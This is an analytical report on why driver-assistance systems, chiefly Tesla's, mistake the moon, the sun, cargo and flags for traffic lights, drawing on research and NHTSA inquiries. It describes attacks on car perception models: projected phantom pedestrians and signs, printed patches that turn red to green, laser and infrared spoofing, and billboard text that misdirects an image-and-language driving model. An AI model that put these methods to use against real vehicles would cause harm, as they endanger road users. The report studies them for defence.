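| Town street with no mapped signal | 1 to 50 | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| Freeway | 1 to 10,000 | 1 to 100 | 1% |

In town, the car should treat an unmapped light as a possible signal and look for more evidence. On the freeway, it should almost certainly ignore the light unless the detection is much clearer, for example because the light grows as expected over several images. Ordinary GPS is accurate enough for this, because the car only needs to identify which road it is on. Barnes and colleagues found that using just the expected number of lights improved precision, which suggests that such coarse information is useful.

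## Experiments with projected images and objects out of place

An owner's video can show that a car reported a false light, but not how often this happens, because owners rarely film a car correctly ignoring a low moon or a truck carrying traffic signals. A video also can't separate the effect of the object from the effect of its surroundings. In an experiment, researchers can change one thing, keep the rest the same and count the results.

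### An elephant in the living room

In *The Elephant in the Room*, Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018) cut objects out of photographs and pasted them into others. They moved each object across the picture in small steps and ran a detector at every position, which gave about a thousand test images for a typical pair of photographs. The photographs came from COCO, a large public collection of everyday scenes, and they tested five detectors trained on the same collection.

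In the title example, the strongest of the five detectors processed an image of a living room with an elephant in it. It missed the elephant in many of the positions where it was placed, and in one it labeled the elephant a chair. It also stopped detecting a cup and a book, and it relabeled a real chair as a couch.

The team then measured how far a pasted object disturbed the detection of everything else. For 29 photographs, they compared the detector's boxes before and after the pasting:

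score = sum of the overlaps between matching boxes ÷ number of boxes

Two boxes that coincide have an overlap of 1. The number of boxes is the larger of the two counts, leaving out one box for the pasted object. If the detector loses one of five objects in a room and finds the other four exactly as before, the score is 0.8.

| Score that counts as a disturbance | All positions | Positions where the pasted object covered nothing |
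|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | 20.6% | 4.5% |
| Below 0.95 | 53.7% | 9% |
| Below 0.99 | 75.6% | 22.4% |

The middle column is partly unsurprising, since an elephant in front of a cup makes the cup harder to find. The last column is more interesting because the pasted object hid nothing, yet the score still fell below half at about one position in 22. The strictest row is less informative because tiny shifts in the boxes are enough to meet its criterion.

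A test on a partly hidden cat suggests why these failures happen. The detector had labelled the cat a zebra. The label stayed the same when the researchers blanked out everything outside the cat's box, but changed to "cat" when they also blanked out the background inside the box. When they then filled the area outside the box with random noise, the label became "dog". So pixels that weren't part of the cat, including some outside its box, affected its label. Rosenfeld and colleagues think this mixing of an object's features with those of its surroundings is probably the root cause of most of the failures.

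Context can also make a detector report objects that aren't there. After the team copied a cow to another place in the same photograph, the detector reported the cow's foot as a remote control when it was near a television. It reported the base of a plant as a handbag or a cup when a person's hand was nearby. The Seattle owner described the same kind of mistake when explaining the false light at the junction, saying the software counted the sun as a signal because it hung between two real ones.

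These results count against the simplest version of the context-free hypothesis, in which a detector identifies an object by its appearance alone. The detectors did use the surroundings, but crudely. They had learned which things tend to appear together, such as a remote control and a television. Nothing in the experiment suggests that they had learned to distinguish an object attached to a pole from one loaded on a truck.

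The study has two weaknesses as evidence about cars. Its statistics rest on only 29 photographs, and a cut-out object has unnaturally sharp edges that may confuse a detector regardless of context.

### When context hides real objects

*Context in object detection* (2025), a review, reports that context generally improves detection but makes it harder when an object is out of place. Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (2026), in *ContextShift*, measured this difficulty with five modern detectors. In one test, they took photographs of a single object and replaced the background with another real scene, blending the edges. Missed detections rose by 90% to 227%, depending on the detector, while false detections fell by 33% to 61%.

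The rise in missed detections is a firmer result than the fall in false detections. The researchers chose backgrounds that contained no detectable objects, so there was probably less in them to mistake for something else.

They also measured how well each object suited its new background:

compatibility = log₂(P(both) ÷ (P(object) × P(scene))) ÷ −log₂ P(both)

Here P(both) is the share of photographs that show this kind of object in this kind of scene. The result runs from −1 for things that never appear together to 1 for things that always do, and 0 means they appear together as often as chance would predict. Suppose traffic lights appear in 5% of photographs, and junctions and motorways each make up 5%. If 4% of all photographs show a light at a junction, that pair scores 0.86. If one in 4,000 shows a light on a motorway, that pair scores −0.28.

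A score of −0.28 would fall in the least compatible fifth of the test, where the detectors were 22.5% less likely to draw any box around the object. The drop was only 3.6% in the middle fifth but 9.9% in the most compatible fifth, perhaps because a pasted object in a familiar scene departs from more specific learned patterns of size, lighting or position.

Pasting alone doesn't explain the pattern. Among 36,335 objects in unedited photographs, the fifth that suited their scenes least had 29% to 66% more misses than the middle fifth.

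A detector that relied heavily on associations between objects and their usual settings would probably have overlooked the signal heads on the truck, because it would rarely have seen a traffic light on a motorway. Tesla's software repeatedly reported them. This is weak evidence that the software gave little weight to the type of road when reporting traffic lights. The evidence is weak because the detectors in the experiments still found most objects even in the least compatible scenes, and because a driver would be unlikely to post a video of a car that overlooked the cargo.

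If the signal heads were lying on their sides, the detection is a little more surprising, because misses rose by 94% on average when Zlotnikov and colleagues rotated objects without changing the background.

Lowering the confidence threshold recovered only some of the lost objects, because in many cases the detector had produced no box at all. Training a detector to discount lights in unlikely places might therefore make it miss real ones, such as a temporary signal at roadworks, that lowering the threshold could not recover.

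The team recovered part of the loss by retraining one detector with about 11,000 extra pictures, in which they had moved, resized or rotated objects or given them new backgrounds. Misses on unaltered photographs fell by 9% to 21%, depending on the kind of change. The detector also produced 22% to 36% more boxes, some of which may well have been false.

### Projected people and signs in front of real cars

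In *Phantom of the ADAS*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020) tested two commercial driver-assistance systems: the one in Tesla's Model X and the Mobileye 630, a camera unit that warns the driver. ("ADAS" stands for advanced driver-assistance system.) They used "phantom" to mean a flat image that such a system treats as a real object.

On a closed road, the team projected a picture of a pedestrian onto the road in front of a Model X with its cruise control set to 18 mph, and the car braked to 14 mph. In a second demonstration, a television standing in for a digital billboard showed an advertisement with a stop sign in the corner for half a second. The Tesla, driving on Autopilot, began to stop in the middle of the road. The Mobileye unit issued a false notification for a projected road sign.

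These experiments record a car's reaction better than any of the owners' videos. In Nelson's moon video, the display showed a steady 64 mph, and the car in front of the petrol-station flags was stationary. In the pedestrian test, the displayed speed fell, and the researchers knew exactly what was in front of the camera.

They also measured how reliably the error occurred by showing a stop sign to a Model X for between a twenty-fourth of a second and a full second. The car detected every sign shown for longer than about 0.4 seconds. If the team ran each video once, this was roughly 100 showings, so the true detection rate under those conditions was probably above 97%. The conditions were easy, however, because the screen was only two metres in front of the car.

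At 36 images a second, 0.4 seconds is about 15 images, so a rule that requires two detections in a row would not have filtered out these signs either.

The experiments didn't include a projected traffic light. Tesla's feature slows for both stop signs and traffic lights, so a similar result with a light is likely, but this is an inference. The cars were also 2020 models or older, and Tesla has replaced much of the software since.

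The Model X also had radar and ultrasonic sensors, but neither could have detected a solid pedestrian where there was only light on the road. Nassi and colleagues explain that such systems rely on the camera in these cases because missing a real person could be fatal. Tesla's traffic-light feature slows for unlit signals for the same reason.

According to an earlier abstract of the study, published in Paganini's (2020) security news article *Phantom of the ADAS*, the problem arises because cars lack deployed communication systems for checking their perception against a third party. If every working traffic light identified itself by radio, a car could check for that transmission before stopping, and so avoid stopping for the moon. It would still need a rule for traffic lights without a transmitter or power.

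The full study emphasises training more. Nassi and colleagues describe detectors as matching features such as shape, outline and colour, and note that the training pictures contain real objects but no projections labelled as fake. They show a detector marking people in printed advertisements as pedestrians. This explanation is close to the context-free hypothesis, but it is compatible with the elephant experiment, in which surroundings changed the result, because a detector may be influenced by the overall scene and still have no way to represent that a person is part of a poster.

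### Judging surroundings, surface, light and depth separately

The countermeasure, which the team named GhostBusters, checks a detection after the main detector has made it. It consists of four small neural networks, each of which receives different information about the same sign:

- The context network receives the area around the sign with the sign itself masked out, and estimates whether a sign would belong there.
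- The surface network receives the sign alone, in colour, and looks for textures such as bricks or leaves showing through.
- The light network receives only brightness. A projected sign usually gives off more light than a painted one reflects.
- The depth network receives the apparent movement of each part of the picture between successive images, which differs between near and far things.

A fifth network combines the results of the other four. Keeping the evidence separate prevents the system from learning to rely on a single clue, such as brightness, and failing when that clue is missing. In about 90% of the test samples, at least one of the four networks gave a different result from the others.

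Nassi and colleagues report that the committee caught 99.4% of phantoms with a false-alarm rate of zero, compared with 97.6% for a single network trained on the same task. They also tested the committee with seven published road-sign detectors. Phantom signs fooled these detectors between 81.2% and 99.7% of the time without the committee, but less than 1% of the time on average with it.

The committee raised no false alarms in the test, but it could still raise some on the road. Assuming half of the 5,108 test images showed real signs, it correctly accepted about 2,550 real signs, and its true error rate could still be as high as 3 ÷ 2,550, or about one in 850. At that rate, a car that passes 100 signs a day would ignore a real one roughly every eight or nine days. The clean pictures also came from ordinary night drives through city streets, so they probably include few real signs in strange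 places, which are the signs a context network is most likely to reject.

The results for phantoms have a similar limit. The team projected them onto nine surfaces and used 80% of the images for training and the rest for testing. If images of the same surface were in both sets, the test was easier than one on new surfaces. However, the team also tested the committee against eight methods of deceiving neural networks, and it was more accurate than any single member by over 50% on average.

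The four networks were built for road signs, so one can only guess how they would handle the accidental false lights. The truck's signal heads would probably pass three of the four checks, because their surface is real, they reflect light normally and they are solid objects. Only the context network could reject them. The petrol-station flags might fail the surface check because they were cloth, but a tall pole beside a road is a plausible place for a sign. The depth network should help with the moon if it has learned how a nearby light moves in the picture, because the moon barely moves.

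The stop sign on the television would also fail a simple size check. A full-size stop sign is about 75 centimetres across, and the one on the screen may have been about 25 centimetres, though that figure is a guess. Software that assumed the standard size would place the sign at three times its real distance. When the car drove 10 metres toward it, the sign would seem to come 30 metres closer, which is impossible for a fixed object.

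### Printed patches near traffic lights

In *Fool the Stoplight*, the Karlsruhe group that developed *TLD-READY* later placed printed patterns under real traffic lights, where a poster might hang, to make a detector report the wrong colour (Pavlitska, Robb and colleagues, 2025). They had full access to the detectors, which an outsider attacking a production car would not have. They concentrated on making red lights register as green and did not try to create lights that weren't there, because they thought the rest of a car's software would treat such errors as implausible.

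On two of the four public datasets the researchers used, the detectors still sometimes reported false lights on the pattern itself. The same happened outdoors with a printed pattern under a portable roadworks signal. The researchers had to add a penalty for green areas to reduce the effect. This is the closest experimental parallel to the Coop flags, as a flat print with patches of the right colour was enough to make a detector report a light. The parallel is imperfect because the researchers optimised their print against the detector, whereas nobody designed the flags to resemble a signal.

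The detectors were versions of YOLO, a widely used family of models that find all the objects in an image in one pass. YOLOv7 was slightly easier to mislead than YOLOv8. The patterns misled the YOLOv7 model chosen for the roadworks signal even though it was almost perfect on pictures of the signal without them, with a mean average precision of 0.996.

Pavlitska and colleagues judged success by eye and give no percentages, so their results can't be compared with the rates in the phantom study. They do describe the conditions in which the error appeared:

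| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Images from four public datasets | Stable changes of colour, most easily on the dataset with the fewest classes |
| Portable roadworks signal, 2 to 10 metres away | Two larger patterns worked at every distance, but the smallest failed as distance grew |
| Automated car, junction with several relevant lights | Altering one light had no effect on the car's decision |
| Automated car, single light, clear sky | Slightly lower confidence, no change of colour |
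| Automated car, single light, overcast | Change of colour possible but inconsistent |

The last three tests used the group's own research car, an Audi Q5, in a closed test area. Its software combines the detector with a map of signal positions and with results from earlier images. The software filtered out false lights, and when the detector missed a real light, it recorded the light's state as unknown. These results directly support the map check, for which the earlier evidence was mostly precision figures from recorded drives. They also show that the map check cannot catch a real light detected in the wrong colour, because the light is still in the right place.

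When the software misread the red light as green, the car drove on without slowing. Closer than 7 metres, the software sometimes identified the correct colour and then misread it again, and the car alternated between keeping its speed and braking fully. Within 2 metres the software always identified the correct colour, but too late for the car to stop before the line, because a car at 30 km/h needs more than 4 metres to stop even when braking at 8 m/s².

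A false red is less dangerous than a false green and may be easier to produce. Pavlitska and colleagues describe earlier work in which a laser aimed at a car's camera changed the reported colour, with a stronger effect from green to red than from red to green. In another study, infrared light, which people cannot see, made the camera detect a false red signal. A driver supervising the car would see nothing to explain the error, and owners who complain of phantom braking often find no visible cause either.

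### Newer driving models

Since about 2024, researchers have increasingly built driving systems from models that process images and language together. Because these models are trained on a great deal of text about roads, one might expect them to recognize that a picture of a traffic light on an advertisement does not control traffic.

*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) included that case in a test of seven driving models in the CARLA simulator. The test uses 100 pairs of short routes. The two routes in each pair have the same road and traffic, but one adds something that was not in the models' training data. In one group of routes, the addition should not affect the driving. It may be a roadworks site in another lane, a crowd on the pavement or a printed picture. The available pictures include a red traffic light and a running child.

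The models did better in this group than in any other, and most lost little of their score. Two of the four models that the team examined closely, SimLingo and PlanT 2.0, drove about 10% slower than on the matching ordinary routes. SimLingo processes camera images and language, so a printed light could have contributed. PlanT receives a list of object positions from the simulator, and its needless manoeuvres came from things like a mailbox placed where a traffic cone might stand. The results suggest that these models seldom overreact to irrelevant things, but they don't show how the models treat a false signal, because the team reports no separate figure for the printed red light.

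The four models reacted much worse to things that did matter. In one scenario a wall blocks the road, and in most versions it carries a photograph of a road. The models' scores fell from around 100 to 0. SimLingo adjusted its path to follow the road in the picture and identified a car in it. But the picture can't be the whole explanation, because a score of 0 means that no run succeeded, including those with a plain brick wall, and PlanT doesn't use images. Gerstenecker and colleagues conclude that the models had learned the simulator's usual obstacles, which did not include walls, and had not learned to recognize blocked roads in general.

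Written words can also cause errors. In an example from *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026), an image-and-language model was told to drive ahead past a billboard that read "TURN RIGHT", but it chose to turn right. It drove on when a check was added for whether text is relevant to the task. The street scene was an edited photograph, and a single example doesn't show how often this would happen. *Robust Driving QA through Metadata-Grounded Context and Task-Specific Prompts* (2025) describes a milder case, in which a model called an advertising board at a bus stop a street sign. The paper attributes the error to the model relying on what its language training made likely and not looking closely enough at the image.

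That error comes from relying too much on context, as with the remote control beside the television. Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar (2026) tested for it in *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?* by asking six open vision-language models (VLMs) yes-or-no questions about driving scenes. When they asked the same questions with a blank picture, the models often still gave confident driving advice.

With the pictures, the models answered between 64% and 80% of the questions about junctions correctly. The weakest, Moondream, was right 85% of the time when the answer was yes and 45.5% when it was no, so it leaned towards yes. A model with this bias will tend to confirm a red light or hazard that the question implies. In another test, the researchers added fog, rain or snow to pictures of clear weather, and the models changed their answers only 29% of the time on average. Gangisetty and colleagues consider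 this too low, although some answers should have stayed the same.

All six models are small, with 2 to 8 billion parameters, and the researchers did not train them on the task. The best of them showed no marked bias towards yes or no when answering about junctions. The results are therefore a poor guide to how a large model trained for driving would perform, but they show that a model can answer fluently about a traffic light without using the picture.

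Training a driving model to pay more attention to traffic lights can also cause more needless stops. *RedLight-VLA* (2026) describes a model that turns images and language into a planned path. Its developers gave extra weight to braking and starting at lights, and trained the model to report the state of the light and the stop line. The share of planned paths that overshot the line at a red light fell from 7.3% to 6.8%, while false stops at green rose from 3.2% to 3.9%. In 1,000 approaches to a red light and 1,000 to a green one, that is five fewer overshoots and seven more needless stops, so the change is worthwhile if an overshoot is at least 1.4 times as bad as a needless stop. Most people would accept that trade at a junction. Away from traffic lights, the average distance between the planned path and the path actually driven also fell, from 0.268 to 0.241 metres, but that average doesn't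 measure how often the model would stop for a light that isn't there.

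## What Tesla and other manufacturers did

Nelson addressed the moon video to Elon Musk and suggested that Tesla's team look into it. A writer at Input noted that Musk had not commented but expected him to reply soon. Musk doesn't seem to have replied, and Tesla doesn't appear to have announced a fix for the moon, the red sun, the truck or the flags.

Nelson later gave more details to ViralHog, a company that licenses viral videos. According to NDTV's *Tesla Autopilot Feature Mistakes Moon For Yellow Traffic Light* (2021), Nelson had just subscribed to Full Self-Driving and was trying it on a four-lane highway in North Carolina. Nelson also recalled thick wildfire haze that made the moon yellower than usual. This account strengthens the case for smoke, but North Carolina lies between the smoky band that NOAA described near the Mid-Atlantic coast and the clearer parts of the Southeast, so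 the satellite analysis doesn't settle the question.

Levin reports that Tesla did correct an earlier, similar error through a software update. Soon after the traffic-light feature came out in April 2020, an owner filmed a car on a 40 mph road slowing for a Burger King sign, which it apparently mistook for a stop sign, before continuing. Burger King then offered a free Whopper to any Tesla owner whose car stopped at one of its signs.

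A year later, another owner filmed a car that always came to a full stop at the same spot in the middle of a road because a billboard there showed a picture of a stop sign. This error is harder to correct than mistaking the Burger King logo for a stop sign. The logo only resembles a stop sign, so training on pictures of it can teach a detector the difference. A good picture of a stop sign looks like a real one, so the software has to recognize that it is part of a billboard.

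### Release notes from 2020 to 2026

Tesla describes its software changes in release notes. Several mention false slowdowns, but none of the notes discussed here mentions any of the objects in the owners' videos.

The most relevant release note is for FSD Beta 10.12, a test version that went first to Tesla employees in May 2022. According to the note, quoted in Tesla North's *Here are FSD Beta 10.12 Release Notes* (2022), the update "reduced traffic control related false slowdowns" through "better integration with lane structure" and improved behaviour at yellow lights. This wording covers slowing for traffic lights and signs but not for shadows or bridges, though InsideEVs took it to mean phantom braking in general.

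Tying lights to the lane structure could help with a false light on an open road, where the software finds no junction to match the light to. But the change probably wouldn't have helped on Nelson's drive, because until 2023 cars with FSD Beta used it on city streets and switched to the older Autopilot software on highways. Tesla also gave no figure for how many false slowdowns the change eliminated, although it reported in the same notes that adding 41,000 video clips had solved 48% of the recorded failures in judging whether a vehicle was parked.

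Two firmware updates in February and March 2022 targeted unexpected deceleration, according to NHTSA. That August, Tesla North's *Tesla FSD Beta v10.69 Release Notes* (2022) listed fewer false slowdowns at slip lanes, the separate lanes for turning right, because the software had become better at deciding whether a traffic light or a yield sign controls them. The light in these cases is real, like the truck's cargo and unlike the moon, but the software misjudges which lane it controls.

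A 2023 recall changed how FSD Beta responded to yellow lights. Tesla's *Recall Remedy Description from Vehicle Software Release Notes for 2022.45.10* describes a trade-off between the braking needed to stop, the time needed to enter and leave the junction, and the distance the car would cover there before the light turned red.

Software with this logic might have displayed Nelson's yellow lights without braking for them. Stopping for a light 50 metres ahead would have meant an emergency stop, so driving on is sensible. If the software had placed the moon 110 metres away, the car could have stopped by braking at only 3.7 m/s², and would have needed nearly four seconds to reach the light. A short yellow lasts less than that, so the software might have braked. It would still have slowed the car for the smoke-reddened sun, because a red light requires a stop.

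S&P Global's *Tesla rolls out FSD v14.3 update with MLIR rewrite* reports that this 2026 version refined "rare edge-case handling." The phrase is too general to tell whether the changes affected false traffic lights.

### Does the error still happen?

No published report seems to describe the moon error on software from 2025 or 2026. Arthur Hasler, a Tesla owner in northern Wisconsin, reviewed three months of driving with version 14 in CleanTechnica's *What Tesla “Full Self Driving” V14 Still Can't Do* (2026). He complained that the software ignored a turn arrow painted on the road and couldn't reliably find a driveway, but his complaints don't include false traffic lights.

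Hasler's drives spanned three full moons, and the summer full moon stays low all night that far north, which may have made the error more likely. But it is unclear from the review how much of the driving was at night. Even if the error happened on one in five full-moon drives, an owner who made one such drive a month would have about a 50% chance of not seeing it in three months.

Newer versions still misread lights and signs. In February 2026, the owner of a new Model Y complained to NHTSA (2026) that the car had braked abruptly during a left turn on a green arrow and was nearly hit from behind. The owner blamed bright sun on the signal. If so, the sun hid or altered a real light rather than producing a false one. In November, Woodard (2026) reported in *Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' One Step Closer To Recreating Human Driving* on a study in which Full Self-Driving misidentified road signs.

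Tesla's own figures are much more favourable. Its *Article 39* dashboard, which presents evidence for an exemption from European vehicle rules, lists over 230,000 scenario tests in six cities, with a pass rate above 99% and no safety-critical events. A 1% failure rate would still mean about 2,300 failures. The tests are also weak evidence about false lights, because each one is an encounter with a predefined road element, such as a traffic light or a roundabout, so a car that slowed for the moon between two junctions would not be counted.

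### How an error could reach Tesla's engineers

In *AP sees the sun as a Red traffic light at dusk*, the owner whose car mistook the sun for a red light asked how to report it. Another owner suggested saying "Bug Report" and a description to the car's voice control, which started an argument about what the command does. Some believed it marks the episode for the next upload to Tesla, citing conversations with service managers. Others said it only bookmarks the car's logs, which stay in the car until a service centre looks at them.

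The second account has better support because it draws on a person known as greentheonly, who had direct access to the cars' software and had never seen Tesla fetch a report unprompted. That observation only covers 2020 or earlier.

Owners were no surer in RNHurt's thread about purple street lamps. One reply said that after a driver disengages Full Self-Driving, the car prompts them to explain what happened and lets them record a voice note. If that is the only prompt, drivers would not be asked about many false lights, because pressing the accelerator to override a slowdown in the older traffic-light feature does not disengage cruise control.

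Tesla can also collect images without a report from the driver. The forum users who doubted the voice command described campaigns in which Tesla has its cars save certain kinds of images, such as images of stop signs, and upload them over Wi-Fi.

Tesla's Andrej Karpathy described such a campaign in a February 2020 talk, which *Tracking the Elusive Stop Sign* summarises. Autopilot had trouble with stop signs partly hidden by leaves, and engineers could tell partly because the boxes around the signs flickered from image to image. They used the examples they already had to train a model to find such signs, then sent it to customers' cars with instructions to return similar images. The cars returned tens of thousands of new examples, which the engineers used to improve the main software.

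The same approach could have caught the Coop flags and the Seattle sun, because both kept changing colour on the screen. The moon stayed yellow, but the software apparently kept losing track of it and detecting a new light, a pattern engineers could also search for.

By 2021 Tesla was running 221 such triggers, according to Dynamically Typed's *Karpathy on Tesla Autopilot at CVPR'21*, which describes a later talk. Tesla first ran a new model in customers' cars without letting it control them. Engineers then examined its predictions, adjusted the triggers, turned wrong predictions into tests, added similar examples to the training data and trained the model again. They went through this process seven times and finished with a million ten-second videos.

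A million ten-second videos come to about 2,800 hours. If a driver meets a low yellow moon straight ahead once in 10,000 hours (an invented figure), a random selection of that size would most likely contain no such moon, but a million cars that each drive an hour a day would meet one about 100 times a day. Tesla's cars therefore encounter many rare objects, but Tesla only collects video of them if a trigger catches them or someone asks for them.

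The Dynamically Typed article raises the possibility that unlit traffic lights on the back of a moving truck could be the 222nd trigger. A trigger for the moon would be simple to write, because the car can calculate the moon's position and save the image whenever the detector reports a traffic light there. There is no public record of whether Tesla made either trigger. In 2021, a video with a million views may have been the most reliable way for an owner to get an engineer's attention.

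### Leaving the decision to the driver

Tesla relies mainly on the driver to override the slowdown when the car reacts to a false light. In its manual, Tesla tells owners never to predict where the feature will stop or continue, and warns that its behaviour "may appear inconsistent". It also warns that stopping at a green light can confuse other drivers and lead to a collision, injury or death.

This works if the driver quickly understands what is happening. A driver who sees no traffic light may need a few seconds to connect the slowdown with an icon on the screen. If the driver hesitated for three seconds, a car decelerating at 2 m/s² would slow from 64 mph to about 51 mph.

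Each press also covers only one junction. If each of Nelson's thirteen false lights had produced a stop line, keeping up speed could have taken thirteen presses in 23 seconds. Tesla says the feature is particularly unlikely to work properly where signal-controlled junctions are very close together, as they seemed to be on Nelson's screen. Even after a press, the car may stop if the light changes before it enters the junction. An orange object that flickers between yellow and red could cause this.

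### BMW asks for the opposite confirmation

BMW announced its version in 2020. According to BMWBLOG, the car responds automatically to signals that clearly apply to its lane. At a complex junction, it shows a traffic-light symbol that the driver can confirm to make the car respond.

If BMW's system can't determine which traffic light applies to the car, the driver must confirm before the car stops. Nicolai Martin, a BMW senior vice president responsible for automated driving, said in Connected Automated Driving's *Wanted* that this prevents "frequent erroneous braking", for example at green lights. He also called BMW the first carmaker to offer the feature, although Tesla had released its own in the United States months earlier.

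The handbook for BMW's electric iX describes three settings, "Adaptive", "Manual" and "Off" (BMW, 2021). In the manual setting, the driver accepts each detected red light by pressing a button on the steering wheel. A green tick then appears and the car brakes to a standstill. The table compares this with Tesla's feature when the driver does nothing and no car is ahead.

| What the software detects | Tesla: driver confirms to continue | BMW, manual setting: driver confirms to stop |
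|---|---|---|
| False red light on an open road | Car slows and would stop | Car keeps its speed |
| Real red light | Car stops | Car keeps its speed |
| Real green light | Car slows and would stop | Car keeps its speed |

BMW's manual setting makes false lights nearly harmless but does not protect a driver who overlooks a real red light. Tesla's design protects that driver but sometimes stops for false lights. Levin sided with Tesla on this in 2021, saying it is arguably safer to recognise too many lights than too few. The argument is convincing in towns but weaker on motorways, which have hardly any real lights to miss.

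BMW's automatic setting is less protective than it sounds. The car asks the driver when several lights make the scene ambiguous, but a lone red sun over a straight road doesn't create that ambiguity. The software could mistake the sun for a signal that clearly applies to the lane, unless the navigation data, which the system consults "if necessary", indicates otherwise.

The speed limit on BMW's feature probably prevents more errors than the confirmation does. The feature works only up to about 80 km/h (50 mph), so it would have been unavailable in the moon, red sun and truck cases, where the cars were all going faster. The limit also means the feature can't help at signals on faster roads.

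MINI (2025), a brand of the BMW Group, describes much the same system with the same speed limit. Its guide warns that detection may be limited when other vehicles hide the lights or a multi-lane junction has several. As in Tesla's manual, the driver remains responsible for judging the traffic and must be ready to brake. Unlike Tesla, MINI doesn't specifically warn that the car may slow for a light that isn't there.

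### Mercedes-Benz warns only when several clues agree

The Mercedes-Benz system warns a driver who seems about to run a red light, at speeds up to about 70 km/h, but the manual doesn't describe it as braking for the light. Before it gives a warning, four conditions must hold:

- The camera has detected several traffic lights.
- All of them are red.
- At least one is beside the car's own lane, on the passenger side.
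- The lamps run red, yellow, green from top to bottom.

These rules would have rejected every false light in the owners' videos. The moon was a single yellow light, and the sun over the freeway was a single red one. The truck's signal heads were unlit, and the letters on the Coop flags had no green at the bottom. The rules use only the image, and most of them check context, which a detector that judges each light by itself can't do.

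Mercedes-Benz can use such strict rules because a missed warning only leaves the driver to drive as usual. Suppose a junction has two signals and the camera detects each one 90% of the time, independently. A system that reacts to either signal would respond at 99% of red lights, and one that needs both would respond at 81%. Missing the other 19% would be unacceptable in a car that drives itself to the junction.

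Strict rules can also cause a missed warning when the camera detects a false light. The Mercedes-Benz system warns the driver only if every light it detects is red. If its camera mistook the sun for a traffic light, as the Tesla in Seattle did, and the sun looked yellow, the driver would get no warning about a real red signal.

The manual also warns that the system may fail or malfunction when the car overtakes vehicles with traffic signs attached to them, a situation similar to that of the truck. Tesla's list of limitations for its traffic-light feature has no equivalent entry, although Tesla says the list is not exhaustive.

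### Why nearly all the known cases are Teslas

Many Teslas could make this error. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (October 2025) estimated that 2,882,566 Teslas had some version of Full Self-Driving. The fleet was smaller when owners filmed the best-known cases, but Dynamically Typed put it at about a million cars in 2021.

Tesla drivers can also see the mistakes, because a false light appears on the screen as a traffic light on an empty road. In BMW's test cars, by contrast, WhichCar reported that the only sign of the new feature was a small icon that lit up when the car detected a traffic light. If the moon switched on that icon for a second, few drivers would notice, and a video of it would show little of interest.

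Many Tesla owners also have reason to film. Nelson, who posted as JordanTeslaTech, had paid for the software days earlier and was on the highway to try it. The video drew over a million views in four days.

These differences multiply, as the table illustrates with invented figures for two makers whose software reports false lights at the same rate, one per million miles.

| | Many cars, detailed screen | Fewer cars, small icon |
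|---|---|---|
| Miles driven with the feature on | 1,000 million | 100 million |
| False lights | 1,000 | 100 |
| Noticed by the driver | 500 (one in 2) | 5 (one in 20) |
| Filmed and posted | 5 (one in 100) | 0.005 (one in 1,000) |

The first maker would get five embarrassing videos and the second almost certainly none, so we can't conclude from the number of videos that Tesla's detector is worse than BMW's.

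The few BMW owners who discuss the feature online complain of missed lights rather than false ones. A driver posting as AP (2025) asked in *Traffic light recognition in U.K.?* how well it worked in Britain. An owner in Kent replied that the car missed some traffic lights entirely and had trouble with those that have turn filters. One in London said the driver had to accept each light from the steering wheel, and one in California said the car only warned of red lights and didn't stop for them. None of the three mentioned a false light, but three replies are too few to establish a rate.

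Reporting bias doesn't explain the whole difference. A Tesla on cruise control can react to a traffic light at motorway speed, and it slows for green and unlit lights as well as red ones. Even with an equally good detector, it would have more opportunities than a BMW to slow for something that isn't a signal.

Novelty probably also affected the reports. The best-known cases date from the first fifteen months after Tesla released the feature, when owners were still testing it and a false traffic light was newsworthy. A driver who saw the same thing in 2026 might press the accelerator and move on without reporting it, so the scarcity of recent moon videos is poor evidence that Tesla has fixed the error.

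## Two US inquiries: braking for nothing and running red lights

NHTSA's files hold far more cases than the videos do, because owners can complain without having filmed anything. The agency spent four years investigating Teslas that braked for no visible reason, and in October 2025 it began investigating Teslas that drove through red lights. The two inquiries give a rough idea of how much harm each error causes, though neither is specifically about false traffic lights.

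### Sudden slowdowns in 695,000 cars

Complaints about phantom braking began to climb in November 2021. NHTSA had 99 by the end of that year and 314 by 16 February 2022, when it opened an inquiry, PE22002, into about 695,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars from model years 2021 and 2022. It had 1,182 by the end of the inquiry, according to *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), the NHTSA document that closed the case. Tesla's records held 25,731 reports. The two sets combined came to 25,900 without duplicates, so Tesla also had about 1,000 of the cases reported to NHTSA.

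Drivers typically described losing 10 to 20 mph at highway speed within one to three seconds, with no vehicle ahead to explain it. That covers a wide range of braking, in metres per second squared:

| Speed lost | In 1 second | In 2 seconds | In 3 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mph | 4.5 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| 20 mph | 8.9 | 4.5 | 3.0 |

A driver stopping comfortably at a traffic light slows at about 3 m/s². The mildest of these slowdowns would feel like slowing for a junction, and the harshest like an emergency stop. NHTSA treated them as separate from automatic emergency braking, which comes with a collision warning.

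The agency identified no collisions. Drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking, and the cars neither came to a complete stop nor left their lanes. If the driver behind brakes just as hard after a short delay, the gap between the cars shrinks by

distance lost = speed lost × delay of the driver behind.

A loss of 20 mph and a delay of 1.5 seconds would shrink the gap by about 13 metres. At 65 mph, a driver following two seconds behind has a gap of 58 metres and would be in no danger. One following half a second behind has 14.5 metres and would end up about a metre from the Tesla's bumper. NHTSA's conclusion that the slowdowns didn't use up enough distance to cause a collision is therefore reasonable for ordinary traffic, but it depends on the driver behind leaving a proper gap.

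NHTSA closed the inquiry on 29 June 2026 without requiring anything of Tesla. The agency cited the low demonstrated hazard and the steep fall in reports, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). NHTSA counted 45 incidents in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. It said that closing the case is not a finding that the cars have no safety defect, and it can act again if new evidence appears.

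### Why the complaints fell

Tesla released two firmware updates aimed at unexpected deceleration soon after the inquiry opened, version 2022.4.5.1 in February 2022 and version 2022.4.5.17 in March. NHTSA doesn't describe what the updates changed.

The updates probably helped, but complaints continued after their release. If the yearly figures count complaints to the agency, as seems likely, about 800 of the 1,182 arrived between the opening of the inquiry and the end of 2023. Some of those must have described older episodes, because NHTSA noticed that complaints rose with publicity from a recall, press articles and the opening of the inquiry itself. With publicity fading over time, the figures exaggerate both the early peak and the later improvement.

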